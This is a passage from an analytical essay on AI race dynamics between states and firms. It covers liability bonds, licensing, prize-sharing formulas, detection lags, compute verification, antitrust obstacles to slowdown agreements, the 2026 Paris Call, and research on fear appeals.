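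Tan doesn't consider when an honest developer gets its money back. A developer seeks a certificate to recover its bond, and it discounts that reward, like any future reward, for the chance that catastrophe comes first. If the custodian returns the money on the day of certification, a bond of 40 is worth 40 to the developer. If the custodian waits five years to be sure the system is safe, a developer who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe in that time values the bond's return at only 20. The bond would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

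If the prize is big enough, no affordable bond will deter a state from deploying first. In this example, if winning is worth 1,000, a state will give up as much as 790 to deploy first. Tan concedes that a developer might treat the lost bond as a fair price for "total strategic dominance".

A licence uses the same certificate without the deposit. The state bans uncertified systems and enforces the ban with existing powers, such as closing a data centre. This doesn't depend on the developer believing in a future, but it does need a test that works. Weil doubts that any set of rules could guarantee safety, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. A regulator who agreed would have to refuse licences until someone learned how. A licence for public release could also come too late, since companies use their most powerful models internally first.

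American states have not gone that far. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In October, Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft of a federal AI safety and security law (Ghaffary, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

### Giving the loser a share

Tan's other remedy makes losing less bad. If the winner has to give the loser a share S of the prize, each state has less reason to deploy first. Tan calculates the share that removes the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it:

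S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

Here π is the chance of success, D is each state's loss from catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. With the numbers above, this gives 20 / (10 + 40), or 40%.

| Loser's share | Each state races if the prize exceeds | Deploying is worthwhile for the leader if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 53.6 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
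| 50% | never | 75 |

The two thresholds meet when the share is 40%, as the formula predicts. At that point both equal 62.5, which is also where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states together. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the required share would rise to about 49%. The share never reaches half, because at an equal split neither state gains anything by going first.

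Doubt about the future weakens prize-sharing less than it weakens liability, because the winner's prize and the loser's share arrive at about the same time and a pessimist discounts both equally. The main weakness is that the winner may not pay. Tan suggests a treaty modelled on the "windfall clause", a proposal for AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits, but a state that AGI had made all-powerful could ignore it. If each state gives the other only a 50% chance of paying a promised 40%, the promise is worth 20%, and they race once the prize exceeds 20.8. Rivals could reduce this problem by exchanging something in advance, such as shares in each other's AI companies, although a dominant state could seize those.

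### How soon a rival finds out

A company that doubts there will be a future may still keep an agreement if its rival would retaliate quickly. In the repeated game with the large prize, a company could cheat for a year before its rival responded, and believing there was a 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years was just enough to make cheating the better choice.

Now suppose the points build up steadily and the rival responds as soon as it notices. The agreement holds if the discount factor over the time it takes to notice is at least 0.95. With the same 3% yearly discount for reasons other than catastrophe, the longest safe delay is:

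| Credence in catastrophe | Longest delay before the rival responds |
|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| 20% within ten years | just under 12 months |
| 50% within five years | 3.6 months |
| 70% within three years | about six weeks |

Monthly inspections could therefore sustain an agreement even between companies that hold the most pessimistic published view. This works only if the gains from cheating arrive gradually. If a month of cheating were enough to win outright, the rival would respond too late.

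In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats by secretly racing builds up a lead throughout the lag. Its rival then starts racing too, but never catches up.

The lag matters only at intermediate levels of danger, where pacing is stable if the lag is short enough. When the danger is low, both firms prefer racing, and no amount of openness makes pacing stable. When it is high, a firm does better to pace even if it could cheat unseen. The next table applies their formula to the same example as before, with 20 years as one unit of time and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety.

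| Yearly hazard when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None is short enough |
| 2.75% | 10 months |
| 3% | 21 months |
| 4% | 7 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

The exact lags depend on the choice of 20 years. In an industry that moved ten times as fast, the hazards would be ten times higher and the lags a tenth as long.

Background risk shortens the lags that firms can tolerate. At a 3% hazard from racing, firms that also see a 20% chance of an unrelated catastrophe within ten years can tolerate a lag of 18 months instead of 21. If they see a 50% chance within five years, they can tolerate only 10 months. A firm that cheats gets its extra profit early and faces the consequences later, so doubt about the future makes cheating more attractive. People who expect catastrophe can still keep an agreement, but they need to see more of what the other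 side is doing.

Faster safety research makes secrecy less harmful because firms that hold AI development to the speed of safety work give up less growth. In the same example, if safety work advances at 60% of the top speed of AI development instead of 50%, the longest tolerable lag at a 3% hazard rises from 21 months to more than five years. Companies might offset part of this benefit by racing harder, as they do in Gan's model.

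Openness makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with any lag, it also remains stable for both firms to race, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

### Checking what rivals are doing

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that even a moratorium in every state's interest could fail if nobody could verify it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September. This access will shorten the lag only if the evaluators can publish what they find, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast the company's research was accelerating.

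Governments that distrust each other would need checks that don't depend on one inviting the other to inspect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare these copies with the developer's records of the training run, while a register of chip sales would make it hard to build a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification methods. Some use features built into the chips or devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of the devices did not yet exist when the paper was written.

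These methods count computing power more easily than they measure what a model can do. In Anthropic's December paper on measuring capabilities for pacing, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's law, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that, so most of these models seem to fall below its threshold. A cap on computing power would have to keep falling to stop capabilities from growing. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so counting chips would help show who is able to race.

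The paper is a small step towards openness because it includes figures for a model from August that was still unreleased in December. This suggests that progress at Anthropic can stay hidden for at least three months.

Tan warns that inspections can also backfire. As long as they show that both sides are far from AGI, each has time to be careful, but if they show that one is about to succeed, the other may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. Fudenberg and Koh don't find this danger because no firm in their model can win outright. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a share of the prize for the loser.

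Short review periods require less trust. At a discount rate of 10%, a 60-day review that delayed all of a company's future profits would reduce their value by about 1.6%. For managers who also see a 50% chance of an unrelated catastrophe within five years, the loss is 3.8%. If they see a 70% chance within three years, the loss is still only 7.9%, compared with 39% for a full-year delay. Two rivals could agree to one review at a time, and each could stop if the other cheated. They should avoid naming a final review, since both would have more reason to cheat if they knew it was the last.

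### Obstacles and progress in 2026

In the United States, companies that agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

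The suit may fail, since supporting the same policy in public is not normally a conspiracy. It still gives company lawyers a reason to advise against detailed talks, because private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Cooperating therefore means accepting a legal risk now in return for safety later, which is unattractive to anyone who discounts the future heavily.

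The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question on this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which safety information companies may share. An agreement to delay products is harder to defend because it limits what customers can buy. A review period required by law would avoid this problem because companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to delay.

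Governments made a little progress on 9 November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The alerts would help companies learn from one another's accidents, but they wouldn't reveal a rival that was racing and had not had an accident. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that slowed down under the agreement could still lose to competitors outside it.

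### Warnings and fatalism

All these measures need support from people who take the danger seriously, but a warning can produce resignation instead of effort. People who hear only that catastrophe is likely may treat the whole danger as background risk, which gives them a reason to enjoy the present. If they also hear of a measure that would work, they have a reason to support it. Growiec and Prettner make this exception to their paradox of doom.

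Psychologists have tested combinations of frightening warnings and specific instructions for decades, mostly on health topics. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), Leventhal, Singer and Jones gave Yale students frightening or milder booklets about tetanus. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and were asked to plan when they would go. About 28% of the students with the map got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those without. The more frightening booklet changed students' stated intentions but had no clear effect on how many got vaccinated.

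Later reviews mostly agree that warnings work better with a remedy, though they disagree about what fear does without one. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when people believed they could do something effective. When people lacked that belief, strong warnings produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the six studies that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured actual behaviour. In those studies, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people thought they could respond to it.

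*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, gives more support to plain warnings. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect on average. The effect was larger when messages included a statement about what people could do, but the analysis found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Fatalism may therefore be less common than critics of alarming messages suppose. However, many of the studies measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

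Evidence from climate change is closer to the case of AI, because no individual can remove either danger alone. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended either with devastation or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical that warming was real after reading the bleak ending. The experiment was small and didn't test whether anyone acted.

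A tetanus shot takes an afternoon and protects the person who gets it, but one voter has almost no effect on an AI race. A warning about AI therefore needs to offer a remedy that ordinary readers can believe in and contribute to. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked better when they asked for a single action than for a repeated one, so asking people to contact their representative before a vote on an AI safety bill is more likely to succeed than asking them to stay worried for years.
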